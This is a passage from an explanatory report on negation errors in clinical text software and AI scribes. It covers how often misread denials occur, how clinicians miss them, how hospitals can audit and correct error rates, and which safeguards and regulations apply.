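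The 24 findings come from at most 24 notes, or 4% of the total, and some describe the same error twice. But the true number of reversed statements could be considerably higher, because the models were told to reject any finding they could reasonably argue against. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with more lenient instructions, the share of confirmed candidates rose from about 10% to 79%, and 96.5% of the notes contained at least one error. Judging by the range of results across error types, the lenient review would probably have confirmed more than 100 of the 167 reversed statements.

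Doctors' judgements suggest that the strict count is too low. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician together accepted 32 of the 33 confirmed findings they checked and all 13 of the rejected ones, though they may have tended to agree with whatever they saw. Fox and colleagues, who sell tools for evaluating AI, did not count errors in notes written by doctors, so their results do not show whether scribes make the record less accurate.

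Once a false denial is in the record, other software may repeat it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that, in tests, nine leading language models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. Copying makes this worse. Steinkamp and colleagues found that about half the text in the US records they studied repeated earlier text. A false "denies swelling" could appear in several later notes and look like independent confirmation.

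### Do clinicians catch these errors?

Hospitals rely on the clinician who signs the note to correct it. Fox and colleagues explain that this review is why a scribe that only summarises consultations does not count as a medical device in Great Britain. Clinicians correct many errors, but the evidence suggests that they overlook some kinds much more often than others.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that is not there.

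*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department in which clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI-drafted discharge documents. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

The trial did not report reversed negations separately. They probably resemble the wrong abbreviations more than the invented statements, because they concern a symptom the doctor did discuss and the sentence reads naturally. If so, doctors would miss many of them, but nobody appears to have measured this. Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors would have caught the errors they found, and they call such a test the obvious next step.

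Other studies suggest that doctors are less reliable at catching AI's mistakes. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports on a study in which most primary care physicians missed critical mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors at the hospital system edited a smaller share of discharge summaries when AI had drafted them, while senior doctors found more inaccuracies in these summaries. The lighter editing could reflect automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and overlook its mistakes. The senior doctors' findings make it less likely that the drafts needed fewer changes.

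Doctors may also miss errors when their only task is to find them. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. False alarms by the automated reviewer may explain some of the difference.

This makes it hard to interpret studies in which doctors assess their own notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Fox and colleagues, reports that 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, finding accidental omissions in 18%. Such a survey counts only the errors that doctors notice, so it misses cases where a patient denied a symptom, the note recorded it as present, and the doctor read and signed the note without catching the error.

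### Has a misread negation harmed a patient?

None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a misread negation, and most could not have done so. The scribe tests by Asgari and colleagues and by Fox and colleagues involved no real patients. *ClinicalBench* used old records, so no clinician acted on the answers. Gkotsis and colleagues compared their detector's output with annotations and did not follow the patients.

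The studies that considered consequences are mildly reassuring. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits and two older OpenAI models, and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. In the trial of discharge documents, reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the final records, but only 58 of those records began as AI drafts. If 5% of all such records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would include none about one time in 20.

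An average can also hide the rare errors that matter most, such as a wrongly recorded denial of suicidal thoughts. To trace harm to a misread negation, investigators would need the original sentence, the software's reading of it and a record of what the clinician saw before deciding. A hospital that keeps only the final label or the signed note could see that a patient received the wrong treatment but be unable to tell that a misread "no" was the cause.

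## How can negation errors be audited?

A hospital can measure how often its software gets negations wrong by having clinicians read a sample of notes and comparing their judgements with the software's output. The audit should check patients' final labels as well as individual sentences, because a label can be wrong even when the software classified every sentence correctly.

### A procedure for a hospital

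An audit of pneumonia labels could follow these steps:

1. Write down what counts as a case. Decide whether to include suspected or past pneumonia, and how to combine several mentions into one label.
2. Draw separate samples of patients whom the software labelled as having pneumonia, patients for whom it found only negated mentions, and patients for whom it found no mention.
3. Shuffle the records and have two clinicians judge each one independently, without seeing the software's answer.
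4. Record how often the clinicians agreed, then have them discuss their disagreements or ask a third clinician to decide.
5. Calculate the rates of missed and false negations among mentions, and of false and overlooked cases among patients.
6. Trace each error to its cause, such as an unlisted trigger or a scope that was too long.
7. Repeat the audit on new records after any change to the software, the note templates or the hospitals that use it.

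The clinicians should judge what the notes say rather than what the patient probably had. Radiologists who checked public X-ray labels against the images, for example, also found errors unrelated to how the labeller read the report. Medical training can make it harder to keep to the text. In the Dutch study by Afzal and colleagues, one annotator sometimes marked a condition as past because the disease is usually chronic, even though the text did not say so.

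The definition of negation can also change an audit's result considerably. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, audited two detectors at a US health system. Two medical students independently judged 2,800 terms and settled their disagreements by consensus. MedspaCy, which uses ConText's rules, marked 884 terms as negated. The students disagreed with 569 of them, so its precision was 36%. In the Dutch comparison, similar rules had a precision of 90% on radiology reports. Part of the gap may come from the students' strict definition, under which "No clear pneumothorax" did not count as a negation.

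Reviewers who see the software's answer may accept it too easily. In *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes* (Elkin, Brown and colleagues, 2005), a single reviewer checked the software's own output, so the reported sensitivity of 97.2% may be too high. *From patient care to research*, a study of Canadian primary care records, avoided this problem by running its algorithms only after the initial chart review.

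At step 6, the cause of an error may lie outside the detector. The diagnostic tool in *NSIDDx* converted "DENIED: pain" into "Pain insensitivity", a different symptom, when it matched the text to a medical vocabulary. In another case, seven symptoms were listed as absent for a patient, but a language model had inferred six of those absences without any explicit denial, and the six counted against the correct diagnosis. An audit that checked only how the detector read negated sentences would have missed both errors.

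### Which records should the clinicians read?

A random sample contains few cases of a rare disease. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 patients would include about ten cases. If the software found nine of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%.

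Sampling by the software's label solves this problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the software labelled 680 as having pneumonia, found only negated mentions for 3,620, and found no mention for 5,700. If clinicians review 200 records from each group, the hospital then has to weight the results by group size.

| Software's result | Patients | Records reviewed | Cases found | Patients per reviewed record | Estimated cases |
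|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 680 | 200 | 144 | 3.4 | 490 |
| Absent | 3,620 | 200 | 1 | 18.1 | 18 |
| Not mentioned | 5,700 | 200 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |

The software found 490 of an estimated 508 cases, so its sensitivity is about 96%. The same weighting gives a specificity of 98%. Without weights, the estimates from the 600 records would be a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of only 88%, because false labels are much more common in the sample than among the hospital's patients.

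Leaving out the weights can also hide many missed cases. Bhasin and colleagues describe software that flagged 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers checked 50 flagged patients and 50 others, and found the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the others. The raw sensitivity is 49 out of 52, or 94%. Because the reviewers read one in two flagged records and one in 20 unflagged records, the 49 detected cases represent 98 patients and the 3 missed cases represent 60. The corrected sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62%.

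The published uncertainty range for that figure, 55% to 68%, looks far too narrow for an estimate that depends on three missed cases. A formula in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of roughly 36% to 83%.

Tang and colleagues recommend reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest, which is practical when the software flags few people. They also tested using a pilot review to decide where to look for missed cases. In simulations, this improved the estimates when missed cases were concentrated among patients with certain risk scores, but helped little when the scores were uninformative. Separating "absent" from "not mentioned" can also help reviewers decide where to look. Patients overlooked because of a false negation will be in the "absent" group, while those in the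 "not mentioned" group may have a disease whose name the software failed to recognise.

The sample size depends on what the audit measures. Su and colleagues calculated that they needed 382 negated terms to compare their two detectors. They expected 15% of terms to be negated, which meant sampling at least 2,547 terms, and they chose 2,800. A hospital that wants to measure a missed-negation rate of about 5% to within two percentage points needs about 460 negated mentions. If 14% of mentions are negated, as in the Dutch data, it would have to read roughly 3,300 randomly chosen mentions. Choosing only one mention per patient prevents a copied sentence from counting several times.

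### What if the reviewers find no errors?

Software can make negation errors even when an audit sample contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 records, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an error-free sample of 300 is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% range for the true rate at about 3/n after n records without an error.

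In the example above, the clinicians found no pneumonia in 200 records where the software had found no mention of it. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of such patients could still have pneumonia, or about 85 of the 5,700. If 85 did, the software's sensitivity would be 83% instead of 96%.

A false-positive rate of 1% can matter a great deal when a disease is rare. If 50 of 10,000 patients have a disease and 1% of the others get a false label, only a third of the positive labels are correct, even if the software finds every case. An audit of 300 patients without the disease could easily miss this. Lowering the upper limit on this rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such records. Reviewing the positive labels directly takes much less work, since even 30 of them would show that most are wrong.

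### Correcting a count

A hospital that knows its software's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can reverse the earlier formula for observed prevalence to correct a count of cases. Rogan and Gladen published this version in 1978:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the pneumonia example, the software labelled 6.8% of patients as cases, and its true sensitivity and specificity were both 98%. The formula gives (0.068 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.98 − 1), or 5%, which is correct. It also gives 5% with the figures for the 20% miss rate.

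This corrects only the total. The hospital learns that about 190 of the 680 positive labels are false, but not which ones, so it can't use the correction to fix a model's training data or a patient's record.

The accuracy of the result also depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which researchers had measured in only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been about 5.7%.

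The formula can give a negative prevalence if the estimated specificity is too low. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's original method for calculating the uncertainty range is known to perform poorly. Edwards and colleagues mention bootstrapping as an alternative, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of both the survey and the validation data.

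Applying a single correction to all groups gives wrong prevalence estimates when error rates differ between them. In the earlier example, both groups had a true prevalence of 5%, but the labels gave 7.9% for group A and 5.9% for group B. Correcting both with the average error rates gives 6.0% and 4.0%. The absolute gap stays about the same, but the disease now looks 50% more common in group A, compared with a third more common before the correction. Using each group's own error rates gives 5% for both, so the hospital has to audit each group separately before comparing them.

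### Tests with paired sentences

Developers can also test software on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they negate a finding. These tests are quick to repeat after every update. A hospital could write pairs based on the errors it has found in its own notes:

| Finding absent | Finding present or possible | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain" | "Reports chest pain" | A common trigger |
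| "fever -" | "fever +" | Symbols |
| "Negative for cough, fever, rash and vomiting" | "Positive for cough, fever, rash and vomiting" | Whether the scope reaches the end of a list |
| "No tumour" | "No improvement of the tumour" | What the "no" applies to |
| "Pneumonia excluded" | "Pneumonia not excluded" | Double negation |

As in the NevIR test of search models, the software should get credit only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly.

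Most published clinical tests of this kind examine language models or models that match images to text. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a competition in which systems judged statements about clinical trials. The competition measured how often a system changed its answer when a statement's meaning changed, and how often it kept its answer when only the wording changed. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes one entry, which recognised 80% of 750 statements that had been reworded to contradict the trial. That figure rose to 90% when the model wrote out its reasoning several times and combined the answers, while consistency on paraphrases rose only from 78% to 80%. The contradictions included more than simple negations, so these figures measure a broader skill than handling negation.

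*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested models with contrasting statements, such as "has pneumonia" and "does not have pneumonia". The performance of specialised medical models fell by up to 33% when statements contained a negation.

*NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) paired statements with the same meaning, one with a negation and one without, such as "No pneumonia is seen" and "Aerated alveoli are seen". All seven medical models tested chose the right description of a chest X-ray less often when that description contained a negation. For CLIP, a general model, the accuracy gap was 15.4 percentage points, and targeted training reduced it to 2.8. The answer key came from labels that a program had extracted from reports, so some answers were probably wrong. But both versions of a question used the same image and labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain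 the gap.

A test for negation errors needs to vary the wording. *CXR-ContraBench* includes a program that corrects models when they wrongly choose a statement of the form "No X". The program stopped working completely when the researchers changed the wording to "Absence of X", "X is not present", "No evidence of X" or "Clear of X". Adding these phrases to its list fixed the problem, but that doesn't show how the program would handle phrases that aren't on the list.

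Tests also need sentences without errors, because a program that flags every sentence would otherwise get a perfect score. The radiology test by Huang and colleagues included 10,790 unchanged sentences and 8,723 altered ones. On this set, Jev distinguished wrongly negated findings from unchanged sentences with an AUC of 0.977.

Tests on hand-picked sentences are useful for finding specific faults, but their scores do not estimate the error rate in real notes, where difficult sentences may be rarer or more common. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* describes a labeller that correctly handled 94 of 100 deliberately difficult sentences. The program searched only the 50 characters before a finding, and in all six failures the main trigger was farther back.

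Developers who automate the scoring should compare assertion statuses, not embeddings, which often miss negation. An audit based on embedding similarity could accept the errors it is meant to find, such as "Evidence of tumour" in place of "No evidence of tumour". *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns about this pair.

### When the reviewers are wrong

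Some apparent software errors are mistakes in the reference standard. Afzal and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen false negations and found that 2 (8%) were annotation errors. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%.

In the later error review by van Es and colleagues, annotators' mistakes accounted for 3% of the rules' apparent false negations, 6% of the biLSTM's and 15% of RobBERT's. The number of annotation errors was similar for the rules and RobBERT (11 and 13), but RobBERT made far fewer errors of its own. As a detector improves, its measured error rate depends more on the quality of the reference standard.

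Correcting all 28 annotation errors among RobBERT's apparent mistakes would raise its F1 score from 0.944 to about 0.952. That correction favours RobBERT because it covers only cases where RobBERT and the annotators disagreed. Nobody would have rechecked a mistake that both made. A hospital that rechecks disagreements should therefore also recheck a random sample of cases where the software and the annotators agreed.

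High agreement between reviewers does not guarantee accuracy. In the delirium study by Cheng and colleagues, trained reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time, but their labels were only 80% accurate when compared with an expert consensus on 100 documents, and half of their positive labels were wrong. Reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other, so the hospital should test its written definition on a few difficult records before the main review. Automatically generated answers need checking too, as the defective references in ClinicalBench showed.

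### Breaking down the results

An overall score can hide a part of the record where the software works badly. Elkin and colleagues' software had a sensitivity for negation of 97.2% overall and 99.4% in the part of the history that lists symptoms by body system, but only 64.7% in the part of the assessment that lists problems and diagnoses. A decision-support system may rely on that part most. Elkin and colleagues did not publish the number of negations in each part, so some of the lowest figures may be based on very few examples.

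Hospitals should report both error rates by note type, site, language and patient group. In the Dutch comparison, the rules were wrong about a third of the findings they marked as negated in GP entries, compared with a tenth in radiology reports. A hospital whose staff write in two languages needs a sample in each, because trigger lists and training data differ between languages.

Results by patient group are rarely available. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) found that researchers who publish rules for identifying patients with a disease usually report only precision. Few report sensitivity and specificity even for all patients together, let alone for each group.

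These comparisons need enough records from every group. If a sample of 300 contains only 30 patients from a minority group and no errors among them, the error rate in that group could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The hospital can review extra records from small groups and weight the results as before.

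## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Adapting a negation detector to local notes has the best evidence, because several studies measured fewer errors afterwards. Human review can catch many of the remaining errors but takes a lot of clinicians' time. Software can reduce that time by flagging doubtful cases, although most of its alarms are false when errors are rare. No study seems to have measured whether any of these safeguards prevents harm to patients.

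| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local adaptation | Missed and false negations caused by local wording | Annotating notes, and doing so again when the notes change |
| A separate label for "possible" | Suspected findings recorded as present or absent | Detectors recognise these findings poorly |
| Human review | Any error the reviewer notices | Clinicians' time |
| Referral of doubtful cases | Errors the detector has low confidence about | Annotated notes for setting the threshold |
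| Automatic proofreading | Reversed statements in the note itself | False alarms |
| The source sentence beside each fact | Mainly missed negations | Reading time |
| A record of the labeller's version and rules | Unexplained changes in labels | Very little |

### Adapting the software to local notes

In the cross-corpus tests by Wu and colleagues, training a classifier on SHARP's own notes raised its F1 score from 0.790 to 0.935. Developers can adapt a language model with less effort by putting local annotation rules in its prompt. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* describes a test of this method at one stroke centre. The researchers wrote a guideline to settle the kinds of cases on which their annotators had disagreed. On 100 other reports, the guideline raised GPT-4o's precision for ten findings from 0.83 to 0.95, while recall changed little.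 The model therefore recorded fewer findings that the reports did not support. Some of the errors it avoided may have been missed negations, but precision covers every kind of false finding.

*RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) estimates that an expert needs one to three minutes to mark all the findings and their relationships in a chest X-ray report. At that speed, annotating the 800 notes that Spiero and colleagues considered necessary for adequate performance would take 13 to 40 hours, or twice that if two people annotate every note.

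Artificial examples can replace some of the annotation work. Shetty and colleagues had a language model write report sentences and label the findings in them. A model trained only on these sentences had an F1 score of 0.937 for absent findings, compared with 0.954 for one trained on the same number of real sentences. A hospital would still need some annotation, because the language model worked from real annotated examples. Adding artificial sentences to the full set of real ones lowered the score to 0.920, probably because many findings in the artificial sentences had no label. Artificial sentences helped most where real examples were scarce. With only 50 real examples of uncertain findings, adding 50 artificial ones raised the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.71.

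A hospital also has to check that the adaptation keeps working, since a new note template can introduce wording the detector has not seen. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of studies on breast cancer pathology reports, found only one study that had tested a model across institutions. It recommends local testing before use and monitoring afterwards.

### Keeping "possible" as a separate label

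Suppose the notes of 200 patients mention "possible pneumonia", and 60 of these patients turn out to have it. Software that can only record yes or no will create 140 false cases if it counts them all as present, and will miss 60 true cases if it counts them all as absent. With a separate label for uncertain diagnoses, developers can leave these patients out of the training data, look for a later note that settles the question, or ask a clinician to decide. A clinician who reads the record can see that the diagnosis still needs confirming.

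Forcing uncertain findings into a yes or no can affect many patients. Liu, Seedat and Ive (2024), in *Modeling disagreement in automatic data labeling for semi-supervised learning*, studied 65,833 chest X-ray reports that both the CheXpert labeller and NegBio had labelled for oedema. Where the two agreed, they labelled oedema as uncertain in 19% of reports. The share may be lower for other findings, because the researchers chose oedema partly for its balanced mix of labels.

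The drawback of adding an "uncertain" label is that detectors are bad at recognising uncertainty. On a set of 511 sentences, the models that Shetty and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 0.93 for absent findings but only 0.62 for uncertain ones. About half of the findings that the models labelled uncertain did not match an uncertain finding marked by the annotators. Developers who add the label should therefore measure its accuracy separately. They also need to keep it in every later step, since a database that stores only "present" and "absent" will force uncertain findings into one of those two categories.

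### When does a person need to check?

Van Es and colleagues concluded that their Dutch detectors were accurate enough for tasks that tolerate a few errors, such as finding candidates for a clinical trial, but not as a stand-alone source of labels for decision support. In trial recruitment, staff check every patient the software selects. A missed negation wastes a few minutes of their time, and a false negation loses the trial one candidate. Labels for decision support may go into a model's training data or a patient's risk score without anyone checking them individually.

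Detectors have improved since then. RobBERT, the best Dutch detector, had an F1 score of 0.944, and the best transformers in the 2026 radiology study by Weng and colleagues exceeded 0.98. That is still not enough for rare diseases. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, doctors ruled a disease out in 3,800. A detector that misses 2% of negations falsely labels 76 of those patients as having the disease. If 500 patients have the disease and the detector finds 490, 87% of the positive labels are correct. If 50 have it and the detector finds 49, 39% are correct.

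The distinction therefore still holds for rare diseases and for any single fact that could change a patient's treatment. It is weaker for training labels for common conditions, where a hospital could reasonably audit a sample instead of checking every label.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the positive labels. At two minutes per patient, checking the 680 positive labels in the original pneumonia example would take about 23 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 patients. Patients with many notes would take longer. This review could remove all 190 false cases but would not find the 10 overlooked ones. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the trial of AI-drafted discharge documents showed.

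### Sending doubtful cases to a person

If a negation detector outputs a probability, a hospital can send doubtful findings to a clinician. For example, it could accept the detector's answer when the probability of negation is above 95% or below 5%, and have a clinician judge the rest.

Letting high-confidence findings skip review works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. When a calibrated detector gives findings a 95% probability of being negated, about 95% of them are. If the detector is overconfident and only 80% are negated, the other 20% enter the record as errors without review.

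Shetty and colleagues tested referral with four small language models that extracted anatomical terms and present, absent and uncertain findings. They chose confidence thresholds on half of the 511 sentences and tested them on the other half. The match score in the table is the number of correctly extracted items divided by the total number that the models or the annotators marked.

| Thresholds | Accepted automatically | Match score, accepted | Match score, referred |
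|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 229 of 255 (90%) | 0.865 | 0.712 |
| Strict | 140 of 255 (55%) | 0.919 | 0.772 |

The referred items had lower scores, so the models' confidence helped show where the errors were. But even with the strict thresholds, about 8% of the items in the accepted group were wrong, missing or incorrectly marked out in the text.

Shetty and colleagues estimate that the strict thresholds would reduce annotation time by 55%. The 255 test items, which they call reports, appear to be single sentences, and a typical report has four or five. If a clinician has to read the whole report whenever the software refers any of its sentences for review, and each sentence has an independent 55% chance of acceptance, only 5–9% of reports would need no review. The true share is probably higher, because difficult sentences tend to occur in the same reports, but the test did not measure it.

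Uncertain findings did not reach even the lowest target score, 0.80, at any threshold. Shetty and colleagues write that they referred every item with a predicted uncertain finding, but they list a threshold of zero for these findings in their results. That threshold would accept them all, so it is unclear whether the test followed the rule.

Recalibrating the models reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 to 20 percentage points for uncertain findings. With the lenient thresholds, the software then accepted 20% fewer items, and the match score for accepted items rose from 0.865 to 0.890. Shetty and colleagues expect thresholds to need adjusting in each new setting, so a hospital would need its own annotated notes to repeat this step. Referral also can't catch mistakes made with high confidence, and a detector that has never learned that "fever -" means no fever may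 make such a mistake every time.

Disagreement between two labellers can also show which cases need review. In Liu and colleagues' study, the CheXpert labeller and NegBio disagreed on 2,351 of the oedema reports (about 4%), often because one labelled oedema "uncertain" and the other "negative". Reviewing 4% of reports is manageable, but CheXpert's labeller builds on NegBio, so the two probably share some mistakes. Liu and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell how many errors this review would find or miss.

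### Automatic proofreading

The safeguards described so far depend on the note being correct. A proofreading program checks the note itself for errors, such as a "no" that dictation software dropped or a symptom that an AI scribe wrongly recorded as denied.

Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, tested whether language models could find errors inserted into chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 wrote reports, then added errors to copies of these and of real reports, so that half of all the reports contained an error. In a negation error, the main text might describe fluid around the lung while the summary reported none. A fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters found 69% of the negation errors, and 87% of those it flagged were correct (F1 score 0.769). The test was flawed, because two reviewers who checked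 a sample confirmed only 30 of the 48 negation errors GPT-4 was supposed to have inserted.

The results were much worse on real reports. Sun and colleagues ran Llama and GPT-4 on 55,339 reports from a New York hospital and kept only the errors that both models flagged. Two radiologists then reviewed 50 of the flagged negation errors. Both confirmed only 12 (24%), and at least one confirmed 31 (62%). Of 50 flagged transcription errors, both confirmed 42.

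Part of the drop is probably because real errors are rare. Suppose a proofreader catches 90% of the reports that contain an error and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows the results for 10,000 reports.

| Reports with an error | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
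| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The proofreader is equally accurate in every row. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than there are errors.

Two studies tested language models on real reports to which no errors had been added. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, on 1,000 US reports. They compared a single prompt with a process in which a smaller model removed irrelevant text before o3 listed possible errors and rechecked them. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 800 Chinese emergency reports. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts and assumes the models missed no errors.

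| | o3, single prompt | o3, with recheck | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 191 | 88 | 207 |
| Real errors among them | 12 | 14 | 117 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 6.3% | 15.9% | 56.5% |
| Correct reports wrongly flagged | about 18% | about 8% | about 13% |

DeepSeek-R1's alarms were true far more often than o3's, even though it wrongly flagged a larger share of correct reports than o3 did with the recheck. This is because errors were more common in the reports DeepSeek-R1 checked. At least 14.6% of the emergency reports contained an error, compared with 1.4% of the US reports. A hospital therefore cannot use a published figure to predict what share of its own alarms will be true unless it also knows how common errors are in its reports.

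The recheck more than halved the number of alarms without reducing the number of errors found. Kim and colleagues estimate that a US radiologist's time costs $4.74 a minute. At one minute per alarm, each real error found cost about $76 with the single prompt and $30 with the recheck, including model costs. Replacing o3 with the smaller o4-mini reduced the share of alarms that were correct to 8.1%. Kim and colleagues checked only flagged reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown. They also warn that clinicians start to ignore alarms when too many are false.

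Neither study counted reversed negations separately. Kim and colleagues sorted errors into wrong locations, wrong numbers, additions and omissions. In the emergency study, "omission" covered both a missing "no" and findings left out of the summary.

A program that reads only the text cannot detect a wrong statement by looking for contradictions if the rest of the report is consistent with it. The checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* therefore compares each report with scores from a program that analyses the X-ray. It correctly judged whether the report and the scores agreed in 98.5% of test pairs, compared with 80.5% for a checker based on keywords and negation rules. But the two performed about equally well (97.4% and 98.2%) when the scores pointed to a finding that the report denied or did not mention, so the advantage did not come from plain negation. To make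 half of the pairs disagree, the test matched reports with other patients' X-ray scores, so it does not show how often the checker would find real errors.

### Keeping the evidence with each label

Software can show each fact it extracts beside the source sentence. A clinician who sees "chest pain: present" next to "denies chest pain" can spot the missed negation without searching the record. Clinicians can catch false negations the same way only if the software also shows the findings it recorded as absent.

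Showing reviewers the source text is easy if the software stores the position of each finding, as the *RadAnnotate* models do. Storing positions also lets a hospital keep identifiable sentences out of the datasets it shares. The review screen in the study by Kim and colleagues shows the report beside the suspected error and the model's explanation, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the alarm with one click. The report text matters more than the explanation, because the model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Neither study measured how many more errors people catch when they can see the source.

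Developers should also record how they labelled a dataset, including the labeller's version, its trigger lists or prompt, any confidence thresholds, how it treats "possible", and how it combines several mentions into one label. These details are easily lost. For example, the translated triggers that van Es and colleagues used probably still included some of Afzal and colleagues' adjustments, which makes it harder to explain why the two studies' results differ.

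Keeping a complete record takes almost no effort. If an audit later finds that one software version misread minus signs, the hospital can use the record to identify every affected dataset and model and relabel the notes.

### Reporting standards and regulation

Reporting standards cover labels only in general terms. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that developers of clinical prediction models should report. These include how they defined and assessed the outcome (the label), how they prepared and checked the data, and whether they did this consistently across patient groups. A developer who took labels from notes would have to describe the labeller to meet these requirements, but the items on outcomes and data preparation don't mention negation.

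Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke (2025), in *Improving the Reporting Quality of Studies on Information Extraction From Clinical Texts*, argue that neither TRIPOD+AI nor TRIPOD-LLM, its counterpart for language models, suits studies that extract information from clinical text. They are developing a separate guideline, CINEX. Its draft has 28 items, grouped under the information to extract, the system's design, the data, the annotation and the results. The published plan for CINEX does not mention negation.

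A standard also helps only if researchers follow it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that checked 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM, found that many described their data incompletely and left out details of their prompts. Without the prompt details, other researchers cannot tell how a model was told to handle a denied or suspected finding.

The EU AI Act goes beyond reporting by regulating the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 10 covers how developers annotate and label data, and requires datasets to be as free of errors as possible for their intended purpose. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They set no maximum error rate and do not mention negation, so developers will have to decide how many misread negations are acceptable.

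US and British rules rely more on the clinician. Showing the source sentence beside each fact would help US decision-support software meet the condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Britain's exemption for scribes that only summarise consultations also depends on a clinician reviewing the note.
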